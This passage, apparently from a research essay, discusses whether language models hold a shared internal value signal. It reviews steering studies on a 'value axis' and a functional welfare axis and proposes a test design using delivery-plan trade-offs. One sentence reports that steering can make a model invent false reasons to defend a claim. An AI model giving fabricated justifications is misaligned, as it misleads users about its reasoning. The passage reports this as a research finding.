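But the axis covers more than value. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, positions on the axis correlated at 0.995 with positions on a separate truth axis. This correlation may overstate how similar the two axes are, since any two directions that cleanly separate true statements from false ones will give similar positions. Still, the axis tracked these judgments even though they involve no trade-off. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for whether the model will endorse a claim. Steering along it could make the model invent false reasons,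 such as stating that I comes before H to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house".

A general signal of approval might still feed into trade-offs. These experiments don't test that, because the model never had to give up some of one good to get some of another.

Another signal that resembles value is how well a task is going. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had a model guess a hidden rule and derived a direction by comparing its activations before and after it satisfied the rule. Steering Qwen3-8B up this axis made it reconsider less often when solving maths problems. After they trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, the axis ranked that word highest in the model's replies 36% of the time, up from 21%. But steering a word up the axis in a list of options didn't make the original model choose it more often. Steering it along a second direction,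 based on what changed after the model first received positive feedback, raised how often the model chose it from 38% to 44%. The first axis does affect behaviour, apparently by making the model persist with what it is doing rather than by making an option more attractive.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a related signal, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Directions found by training models in a neutral maze also affected the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks. The study presents evidence that the signal existed before reinforcement learning. If so, training can connect new rewards to an existing scale instead of creating one.

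### Telling a currency from a correlate

A decisive experiment would test a model on conflicts it had not been fitted to, steer its representation of one option at a time, and measure the results in amounts of each good. Researchers could have the model choose between delivery plans that trade delay against charge, and between others that trade charge against the risk of broken glass. They would fit exchange rates to these choices and find a direction in the model's activations that tracks each plan's worth. They would save conflicts between delay and breakage for the test.

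Suppose the choices imply that a point of charge is worth two minutes and avoiding a broken glass is worth ten, and the researchers find that pushing a plan one step up the direction makes up for four extra minutes of delay. If the direction is a common currency, the same step should also make up for losing two points of charge, or for a 40% risk of breaking a glass. These rates should hold in the withheld conflicts too.

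The researchers should also ask which plan the model would reject. A direction that only draws attention to a plan might make the model name it more often in answer to either question, whereas a plan that has gained value should be rejected less. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the direction carries | Plan chosen more often? | Plan rejected less often? | Step worth the same across goods? |
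|---|---|---|---|
| A common currency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The value of one good only | When that good is at stake | When that good is at stake | No |
| Attention to the plan | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Caution | Only if it is the safer plan | Only if it is the safer plan | No |
| Information the model doesn't use | No | No | No effect to compare |

A final check is to swap the direction's readings between plans. If one plan saves eight minutes and another saves four points of charge, they are worth the same at these rates, so swapping their readings should not change the model's choice. Replacing the first plan's reading with that of a plan that saves only four minutes should make the model choose as if the first plan were half as good, even though the model can still correctly report that it saves eight.

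Gilg and colleagues steered single options but did not measure how much of each good a steering step was worth. Che and Wu withheld whole pairs of values but steered the entire response instead of one option.
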